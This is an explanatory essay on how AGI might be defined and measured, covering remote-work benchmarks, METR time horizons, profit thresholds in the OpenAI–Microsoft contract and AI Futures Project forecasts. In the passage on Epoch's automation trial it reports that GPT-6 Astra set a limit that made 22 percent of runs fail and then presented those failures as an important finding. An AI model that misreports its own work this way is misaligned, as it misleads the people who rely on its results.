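An AI agent gets the brief and the files, works alone and hands in a result. Three judges compare it with the professional's version and grade it as worse and unacceptable to a reasonable client, equally good and acceptable, or better. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that a majority of the judges grade as equally good or better. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, so the judges now assess the work as a whole. They agree with each other 94 percent of the time.

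The judges took 11.4 minutes per comparison on average. That is long enough to notice a corrupt file or a childish drawing, but perhaps not a subtle error in an architectural model, so the test may become too generous as the work improves. But an AI system wouldn't need to score 100 percent to equal the professionals, because a second freelancer with the same brief would sometimes do worse than the first. Two equally good freelancers should each match or beat the other a little more than half the time, because ties count as successes for both.

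### From 2.5 percent to about 16 percent

The best system at launch was Manus, a commercial AI agent, with an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or six of 240 projects. Here too, the result depends on whether projects are counted or weighted by pay, since those six were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2 percent.

Across all the systems in the first round, the judges rated 46 percent of the results as poor in quality and 36 percent as incomplete. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

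Progress over the following winter was slow, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached only 4.2 percent by February 2026. The next round of tests, in mid-2026, produced much higher scores. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5.

Other reports give Fable 5 a score of 16.1 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluators could score only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. That score means 35 successes, so even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6 percent. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty.

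The government then lifted its export controls, and Anthropic announced on 30 June that it would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, still gave the score as 16.1 percent on 6 July. By late July the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, showed 15.8 percent, or 38 successes out of 240. The evaluators presumably ran the last 22 projects after regaining access, and Fable 5 passed three. If so, 15.8 percent is the complete score and replaces the provisional 16.1 percent.

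The difference between the two is small compared with the uncertainty in either. Scale Labs gives no margin of error, but with 240 projects, chance alone could shift a rate by nearly five percentage points either way. Fable 5's rate on similar projects could therefore be anywhere from about 11 to 20 percent.

Fable 5 also had more time and better software than the systems of 2025. Those systems had a time limit of one hour and lacked much of the software they needed, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026). By mid-2026, a system could spend up to 24 hours on a project, using a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent criticised the system's drafts until it approved one or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

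Part of the rise since October 2025 is therefore due to the setup. But much of it probably comes from the model, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored about half as much as Fable 5 or less under similar conditions, though with a smaller budget. Half the projects originally cost $200 or less, so the client wouldn't save much if Fable 5 spent its full $150 on one of them.

No RLI score seems to be public for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or other models released since July. Human judging is slow and expensive, so it is hard to test every new model. The current rate is probably higher than 15.8 percent.

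The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human judges with an AI judge, which it adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent instead of 6.3 percent, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8 percent instead of 8.3 percent. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, alongside a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. To catch this mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which current AI agents are still bad at using.

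### GDPval and APEX-Agents

OpenAI's GDPval covers a wider range of occupations. As Brand and Burnham describe it, OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a prospective client, using a price list and international standards that the manager has to look up. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer, or call it a tie.

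GPT-5.2 Pro had the highest GDPval score in February 2026, at 74 percent. The experts preferred its work to the professionals' on 60 percent of the tasks and called a tie on another 14 percent. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a higher score since. Taken literally, the result means the model outperformed professionals on most of the tasks. If GDPval were a fair sample of economically valuable work, GPT-5.2 Pro would have come close to meeting the Charter definition of AGI. Anyone who thinks it fell well short has to argue that GDPval leaves out something important.

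APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers only investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals in those fields wrote its 480 tasks and revised them, with help from AI models, to make them harder, so the tasks may be less typical of the jobs than they look. Each comes with a deliberately messy set of files. In one task, the system has to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under EU law, and the files include some about a different client and about privacy laws outside the EU. An AI model grades each answer against a list of facts the answer should contain.

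Opus 4.6 led APEX-Agents in February with a score of 30 percent. By late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5 percent, each with a margin of error of nearly five points. Mercor had released a new version of the tasks in the meantime, so the scores may not be comparable, but the new version alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

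The three tests differ in almost every respect:

| | RLI | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Origin of the tasks | Real freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts |
| Usual result | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Documents and spreadsheets | Text answers |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Judges | People | People | An AI model |
| Best score in February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |
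| Latest best score | 15.8% (July) | 74% (February) | 75.5% (September) |

### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 71 percent on GDPval and 2.5 percent on RLI. It ran at a higher level of effort on GDPval, but that could hardly account for a gap this large. The method of judging doesn't explain much of the gap either, since in both tests people compare the AI's work with a professional's, and a tie counts as a success.

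Brand and Burnham offer two explanations. RLI projects take people longer, and AI models are generally worse with images, sound and video than with text. Later evidence favours the second. The Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how long professionals had taken to complete them, and found that the models did no worse on the longer projects and perhaps slightly better. The models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours.

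So the type of work seems to be the main reason. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and report writing was one of the few things AI systems could already do well in the first round of RLI. Mazeika and colleagues argue that GDPval tests activities common to many professions, such as writing and searching the web, so a high score shows that AI could assist many people, but not that it could complete their projects.

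GDPval is also easier in some smaller ways. For example, about 5 percent of its tasks involve analysing or predicting something that has since happened, so a model with web access may be able to look up the outcome.

But RLI is also a skewed sample of remote work. Its judges have to be able to assess a project by looking at or listening to it, so the test contains an unusual amount of design, video and audio. A representative sample of self-contained remote work would include more writing than RLI and more design than GDPval, and the best models would probably score somewhere between their scores on the two tests.

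### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, by contrast, measures capability on tasks that have no client or price. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score the results. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The 50 and 80 percent horizons are the human completion times at which the curve gives the agent a 50 or 80 percent chance of success.

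How much shorter the 80 percent horizon is depends on how steep the curve is. The calculation is easiest with odds. A 50 percent chance of success means odds of 1 to 1, and an 80 percent chance means odds of 4 to 1. If *T* is the human time for a task, *H* is the 50 percent horizon and *k* is the steepness of the curve, then

odds of success = (*H* / *T*)^*k*

so the 80 percent horizon is *H* divided by 4^(1/*k*). When *k* is 1, the odds halve each time the task gets twice as long, and the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. METR put GPT-5's 50 percent horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. With that steepness, GPT-5's 80 percent horizon would be 34 minutes, and its 99 percent horizon would be under a minute and a half. With *k* at 0.5, a flatter curve, the 80 percent horizon would be less than nine minutes.

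METR finds that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, so requiring an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent delays a threshold by a roughly constant number of months. If the 80 percent horizon is a quarter as long as the 50 percent horizon, it reaches any given length two doublings later, or about seven months at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months.

An employer who needs reliable work might care more about the 80 percent horizon, or an even stricter one, but the 50 percent figure is an average over tasks that a model completes with varying reliability. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a manager could tell in advance which tasks were in the first group, GPT-5 would be much more useful than its average suggests.

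The exact length of a horizon is less certain than how fast horizons grow. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks without assuming such a simple curve. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. A small improvement in a model can therefore change a horizon in that range a lot. This especially affects 80 percent horizons, because they are shorter. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

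A larger problem is that a time horizon for software tasks may not predict performance on other work very well. Cotra gave the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, and the median RLI project took a professional 11.5 hours. If the horizon applied to freelance work, Opus 4.6 should have completed around half of the 240 RLI projects, but it completed ten.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) helps explain why. It applied the same method to other areas, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. The horizons there also grew exponentially, but from very different levels, and those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Many RLI projects depend on visual computer use, since the system has to operate design programs and look at the results.

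The gap may be large even in technical work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style 80 percent time horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about AI on their internal research tasks. The METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a different index instead of using METR's own measurements, but their direction is consistent with METR's cautions. METR compares its human testers to new hires or outside contractors who don't know the project, and it has found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a computer scores it.

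### Self-contained tasks and whole jobs

Brand and Burnham argued in February 2026 that even very high scores on RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents wouldn't show that AI could automate whole professions. In all three, a system gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. People at work usually talk with a client several times to find out what the client wants, and they revise their work after feedback. RLI and GDPval supply exactly the information needed, which is fairly realistic for freelance work but not for most office jobs. None of the tests requires knowledge of a company's policies, its strategy or what it tried last year.

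They expect AI systems that score highly to change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming. People would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning them, delegating them to AI and checking the results.

Epoch AI's attempt to automate some of its own work supports this argument. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks drawn from its staff's work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the standards that Epoch sets for its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Even so, Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A colleague who didn't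 check the setup might have published the finding.

The same trial shows how automation can advance one task at a time. Epoch removed a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing solved tasks leaves only harder ones in the average score, which therefore understates how much the models can do.

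Mazeika and colleagues are more willing to draw conclusions from a very high score. They accept that a system could complete every RLI project and still be worse than people at tutoring or managing a team, but they argue that a system able to automate all current remote work, without special preparation for the test, would probably have many of the same general mental skills as people and could learn new jobs as they arose. Brand and Burnham would presumably reply that such a system would have to pass a broader test than any of these. Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to acquire it matters here because a developer could raise the score by training a model on thousands of similar projects.

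A test of "most economically valuable work" would first need a better sample. GDPval has the widest coverage of the three, but it includes the same number of tasks for each occupation, regardless of how many people work in it or what they earn. It also leaves out mainly physical occupations. If, hypothetically, tasks like GDPval's took up 30 percent of all paid hours, a system that could do 74 percent of them could do about 22 percent of all paid work, plus some unknown share of the rest. Its developers would need to test it on the other 70 percent before claiming that it could do most paid work.

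Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, reject this approach to sampling. They think AI revenue will at first come mostly from a few fields where the best models pay off most, such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. Their test, on which the best model scores 12 percent, therefore focuses on those fields and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. This choice of tasks is reasonable for predicting where AI companies will make money, but a system could get full marks and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

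The test would also have to last longer and involve other people. A system might work at a firm for several months, with access to the firm's files and staff, and deal with changing instructions from managers and complaints from customers. The evaluators would have to record its running cost and the hours people spent supervising and correcting it, since the Charter limits neither. They would also need to put human newcomers through the same trial, since some of them would fail too.

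Such a trial would be expensive, and its results would soon be out of date. Each project on RLI takes at most a day, yet Anthropic has released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 since the evaluators tested Fable 5 on it. By the end of a six-month trial, most employers would probably have replaced the tested model with a newer one.

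## Profit and revenue as thresholds

Profit and revenue are easier to measure than the share of paid work an AI system could do, and companies already track them. Until April 2026, the definition of AGI with the most at stake was reportedly a sum of money in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, an early investor in OpenAI and its main cloud provider.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI wrote then that it needed a lot of capital for computing power, and that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" rather than build a product, which would change its focus. Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement through the companies' later statements. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved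 AGI. The only definition of AGI that OpenAI had published was the one in its Charter, which Willison considers too vague to determine when a licence ends.

The companies reportedly agreed on a more concrete definition in 2023. In December 2024 the news site The Information described documents that OpenAI had given its investors. According to these, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with the "ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

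The $100 billion threshold makes more sense as a financial term than as a measure of intelligence. OpenAI had capped its early investors' total returns at that amount, so Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI's systems could generate enough money to pay those investors in full. In 2023, the columnist Matt Levine had imagined OpenAI handing its investors a cheque for their capped return and saying goodbye.

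The reported definition refers to an *ability* to generate $100 billion in profits, so OpenAI might meet it years before earning that money, or without ever earning it. Press summaries often shorten the definition to "AGI is $100 billion in profit", which would make it outcome-based. The definition, as reported, also has no time limit, so a product that makes $1 billion in profit a year could meet it over a century, though that wouldn't be a reason to call the product AGI.

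In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement under which OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement didn't define AGI. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies said the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged, but they didn't give the definition there either. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the panel would have to judge a system's abilities or its earning power, which require quite different expertise.

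Two months later the question no longer mattered, because the companies had replaced AGI in their agreement with dates and a maximum payment, which are easy to check. Under the terms published on 27 April, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Verge came to the same conclusion about the clause.

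### Who gained from an early or a late declaration

Under the original arrangement, an early declaration of AGI would have favoured OpenAI, which could then have kept its best technology to itself or sold it to Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft wanted the declaration to come late or never, since it would lose its rights just when they became most valuable. The $100 billion threshold protected Microsoft against a declaration based on an impressive demonstration.

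OpenAI also had reason to wait before declaring AGI. It relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, and a declaration that Microsoft disputed could have put both at risk.

The October 2025 agreement lowered the stakes of declaring AGI by letting Microsoft keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would still lose its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would end in 2030 anyway. The revenue share was a fifth, according to *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026).

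A fifth of OpenAI's current revenue, about $50 billion a year, is $10 billion. Had the October terms survived, a year's delay in declaring AGI could have been worth up to that much to Microsoft. The net gain would have been smaller, because Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI and so had a claim on part of whatever OpenAI kept. On these figures it would have come to roughly $7 billion. (The agreement also spread the payments over a longer period, which would have reduced the gain in any one year.)

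Microsoft had one reason to want an early declaration. The October terms let it pursue AGI on its own, but any models it built for this using OpenAI's technology before a declaration were subject to limits on computing power. Those limits were well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they probably mattered much less than the revenue.

An independent panel reduces this conflict of interest, but it can't make a vague definition precise. By the time Brockman made his "AGI era" remark in September 2026, there was no panel to convince, and declaring AGI would not have stopped any payments.

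### Two invented firms

A profit threshold can count a system as AGI when it isn't, or fail to count one that is. Suppose a firm called Clickwise sells a program that predicts which advertisement a person will click on but can't write a letter or answer a question. Advertisers pay $20 billion a year for it, and the business costs $7.5 billion a year to run, leaving a profit of $12.5 billion. After eight years, Clickwise reaches $100 billion in total profit and has AGI according to the threshold. Profits on this scale are plausible, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising.

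The other firm, Polymath, has a system that can do any desk job as well as an experienced person. An hour of its work costs $1 in computing, while a person would cost $40. If Polymath were the only seller, it might charge $20 an hour and sell 10 billion hours a year. Its profit would be $190 billion a year, and it would pass the threshold in a little over six months.

But four rivals have systems just as good, and they all undercut each other until the price falls to $1.05. Even if Polymath now sells 40 billion hours a year, its profit is five cents on each, or $2 billion in total, and it needs 50 years to reach $100 billion. The system is the same in both cases, but its customers now get nearly all of the benefit.

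Profit therefore depends on how far a company is ahead of its rivals as well as on what its system can do. This is a problem for forecasts about jobs, because a profit threshold might stay unmet throughout the largest change in employment. The 40 billion hours sold under competition equal the yearly work of about 20 million full-time employees, compared with 5 million when Polymath had no rivals. Some of those hours would be new work that nobody would have bought at $40, but cheap AI could still displace more people than expensive AI while its makers earned almost nothing.

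Under the reported wording, "ability to generate", Polymath could still meet the threshold if the judges considered what its system would earn without competitors. They would have to assume a hypothetical market, with a price and a number of customers, and their answer would depend on those assumptions.

### What the companies earn

No AI company has come near the threshold on published figures, and OpenAI is losing money. Its operating loss last quarter was $13.5 billion, which was more than its revenue, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). It expects to use $45 billion in cash this year, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). If the $100 billion threshold is cumulative and losses count against it, OpenAI is further from it now than when it signed the 2023 agreement.

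Anthropic looks financially healthier than OpenAI. Its revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, and Landymore writes that its operating losses over its whole history total less than OpenAI's in that quarter alone. But Anthropic is still far from a profit of $100 billion.

Reports on AI companies usually give *annualised* revenue, which in its simplest version is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A firm that takes in $1 billion in January and grows by 10 percent a month takes in about $21 billion over the year, but its annualised revenue in December is $34 billion. OpenAI's figure is partly a forecast, because it combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, based on their recent use.

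By this measure OpenAI finished November at about $50 billion, nearly 20 percent below its target and about the same as two months before. Its revenue had grown by 50 percent between the second and third quarters. Insiders blamed the shortfall on the disappointing debut of its newest model, GPT-6.2, and on customers who hadn't increased their spending. OpenAI replied that it was in the "very early stages" of realising the technology's economic potential and that its advertising business was growing fast.

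If OpenAI kept a fifth of $50 billion in annual revenue as profit, it would take ten years to accumulate $100 billion, leaving aside its past losses. With ten times the revenue and the same margin, it would take one year. A forecast of when OpenAI will pass the threshold is therefore mostly a forecast of its sales, prices and spending. A company could have extremely capable systems and still make no profit if it spent all its income on training the next model.

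### Suleyman's million-dollar test

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later ran Microsoft's AI division, proposed a much smaller financial test. An AI system has to turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. It would find a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People could approve certain steps and sign the legal documents, but the AI would do the work. Suleyman presented this as a modern Turing test for "artificial capable intelligence", a stage he placed before AGI.

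This test has a large advantage over the $100 billion threshold because it measures what one system does rather than what a company earns. Clickwise's program would fail because it couldn't handle an email to a supplier, while Polymath's would have a fair chance, whatever its owner charged for it. The test also requires planning over months and dealing with other people, which tests of paid work mostly leave out.

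One system turning $100,000 into $1 million would show little, because it might have won by gambling. A fair bet that pays ten times the stake succeeds one time in ten, so if a developer ran 100 copies and each bet everything, about ten would end up with $1 million. The evaluators would need to ban speculation and count how many copies succeed. They would also need a human comparison, since most people given the same money and a few months would fall far short of $1 million.

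Competition could also lower the pass rate as good systems become common. The first system to spot a profitable gap in a market may make its million, but if a thousand copies spot the same gap, they will drive the price down and most will fail. A system that passed would have shown skill in running a small online shop, which is one job among many, so a work-based definition of AGI would still require evidence about the others.

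### Automated Coder and TED-AI

Revenue can also serve as evidence of ability without being part of a definition. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027* and forecasts of several milestones, uses it this way.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) defines two terms. An *Automated Coder* exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists at nearly every mental task. In the group's charts, "AGI" means TED-AI.

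The Automated Coder is a work-based milestone for a single occupation. A company reaches it when it would rather lay off its software engineers than give up its coding AI. It can do so without laying anyone off, though the milestone is easy to misread as a forecast of layoffs. Suppose a company's engineers produce 100 features a month without AI, its AI agents produce 110 without engineers, and the two together produce 400. The company has an Automated Coder because it would keep the AI if it had to choose. But it doesn't have to choose, and it would be foolish to dismiss its engineers and lose 290 features a month.

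TED-AI is defined by capability, but in its November update the group describes it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. This work-based definition may be harder to meet, because a system could beat top experts at nearly every mental task and still lack the firm-specific knowledge that many jobs require. The group evidently expects AI to meet both definitions at about the same time.

### How the August forecast uses coding speed

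The April forecast relied on METR's time horizon for software tasks. The group lists two big weaknesses of this method: nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and people disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards. In April one of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, reduced the required 80 percent horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With the four-month doubling time he was using then, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

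In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more methods, based on revenue and on *coding uplift*. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes in its simplest model that this grows exponentially. If *U* is today's uplift, *A* is the uplift at which AI counts as an Automated Coder, and *d* is the doubling time, then

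months until Automated Coder = *d* × log₂((*A* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The evidence for these numbers is thin. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less likely to take part. In April, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 on average, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. Changing one of Kokotajlo's estimates at a time gives quite different dates:

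| Estimate changed | Months | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months, whereas the dispute over how much AI helps programmers today changes it by 20 months. The exact threshold therefore matters less here than estimates of AI's current effect, and anyone with good measurements from inside an AI company could settle much of that dispute.

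The doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That would imply a doubling time of two months, which the group lengthened to about 3.5 because one model was unusually good for its date. The group argues that employees who always exaggerate would still show roughly the right growth. That may be so, but the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding software and the later one is a geometric mean, so some of the rise could be due to the change of method.

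One reader objected to extrapolating uplift at all. If AI multiplies what engineers do, then with no engineers the result is zero, however large the multiplier. On this view, forecasting an Automated Coder requires evidence that AI can work without human coders. The AI Futures Project replied that AI is doing a growing share of coding and will eventually do all of it, so uplift indicates how close it is to that point. The reply holds only if the last few tasks are not much harder than the others. In Epoch's attempt to automate its own work, even the best models left something for people to fix, which lends the objection some support.

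### How it uses revenue

The revenue method starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The leading AI developer's annualised revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on this index. In August, the index stood at 161 and was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend the relationship between revenue and the index into the future and guess how much revenue a company would have when it had just achieved an Automated Coder. They then find the index level that matches this revenue and the date when AI will reach it.

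Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading company has annualised revenue of $50 billion and the guess is that the Automated Coder arrives at $500 billion. Revenue then has to grow tenfold, or 15 points, which takes a year if it grows tenfold annually. If the guess is $2 trillion, revenue has to grow fortyfold, or 24 points, which takes about a year and seven months. Quadrupling the guess adds only seven months because growth is so fast. The assumption that such growth will continue matters more. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expect a slowdown and put current growth at five to seven times a year. At six times a year, reaching $2 trillion would take about two years.

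One advantage of relating revenue to ability rather than to dates is that if a shortage of data centres slows AI progress, the revenue forecast slows too. But nobody has observed the revenue of a company with an Automated Coder, and the group admits that the level of revenue corresponding to one is less clear than the level of uplift, to which it gives the most weight.

The three methods gave surprisingly similar dates, and Kokotajlo considers this a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is a modest reason, because the same person chose the numbers for all three, and all three depend on the same projections of computing power and ability. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results when choosing their estimates, but may have been biased towards their existing views. One of them, Eli Lifland, had already seen the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift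 estimates.

### The dates in April, August and November

These are the forecasters' median dates for an Automated Coder, after they adjusted the model's output by judgement:

| | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 80 percent range in August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
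| Brendan Halstead | | | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

The new methods moved the dates forward by roughly half a year, much less than the April revision did. Kokotajlo's date is earlier than the simple model's date of May 2028, partly because AI speeds up its own development in the full model.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same definition of AGI, the same model and most of the same evidence, yet their medians are more than two years apart and the far ends of their ranges differ by 40 years. Lifland allows more for mistakes in the model and for a shortage of training data. He did the same with the group's previous model, choosing 2030 for a similar milestone when the model gave December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

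All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The group stated this assumption explicitly only in August. A forecaster who expected regulation could accept every number in the table and still give later dates.

The timelines forecast in August were out of date by November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 percent.

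The forecasters all now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, meaning that a company would choose AI researchers with no people over a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Kokotajlo's figure was 23 percent in August, according to a reader who had checked the group's website.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He also thinks some forecasters are overreacting to one report, even though AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. The November forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, which ranges from 1.3 to 3, so the next estimate could move the dates again.

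### What could break the link between revenue and ability

None of the simple models in the November update uses revenue. Revenue would have been a confusing main guide, because OpenAI's was flat in October and November while METR found that AI research was speeding up. This suggests that revenue and the pace of AI research can diverge, but two months at one company are weak evidence, and the group follows the leading developer, which by then was Anthropic.

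Competition is the most obvious cause, and it works as it did for Polymath. A reader of the AI Futures Project pointed out that if enough companies had models close to the best, competition could hold down revenue while ability rose without limit. Others worried that revenue could rise without any gain in ability. A company can sell more of the same AI without getting closer to one that works without human coders. One reader suspected that much of the revenue of 2026 came from trial projects and from customers who were buying with money lent by their suppliers.

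The group itself mentions profit margins and the division of computing power. An AI company has a limited number of chips to divide between serving customers and doing research. If it split them evenly and then developed an excellent AI researcher, it might well move most of them to research, and its revenue would fall just as its AI gained its most important ability. A company might also withhold its best model for safety reasons, or a government might restrict access, as the United States briefly did with Claude Fable 5.

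Advertising also weakens the link, because OpenAI's advertising income depends on how many people use its products and for how long, which has little to do with whether its models can replace a software engineer. That income may soon matter more. In a memo in early December, Brockman told staff that "time-discounted revenue" was now the company's most important measure, ahead of "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, and that they should plan for the next six months instead of the next two years. Constantin connects the change to OpenAI's plan to go public next year. Staff who follow the memo will choose projects that bring in money soon, so OpenAI's revenue could rise faster than its models improve.

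Even if nothing disrupts the link between AI ability and revenue, revenue can't keep growing at the present rate for long. Starting from $50 billion, tenfold annual growth gives $5 trillion after two years and $50 trillion after three, a large part of the world's annual output. Revenue growth has to slow well before then, whether or not progress in ability does, unless the world economy starts growing faster than any country ever has.

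## How the wording of a question changes the forecast year

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do all human work. The median forecast was 2047 under one wording of the question and 2116 under another.

### Every task or every occupation

The survey's 2,778 respondents had all recently published at one of six leading AI venues. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,714 answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about the full automation of labour. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the 69-year gap between the forecasts is very unlikely to come from a difference between the two groups.

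High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour exists when unaided machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

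The question about full automation of labour asks when machines *could be built* to do each occupation, so it uses a work-based definition, as HLMI does. Sarma and colleagues overlook this when they write that full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Their reading would mean that AI researchers expect machines to be able to do everything by 2047 and the economy to take another 69 years to put them to work. Because both questions ask what machines could do, the gap between the two dates isn't evidence about the speed of adoption.

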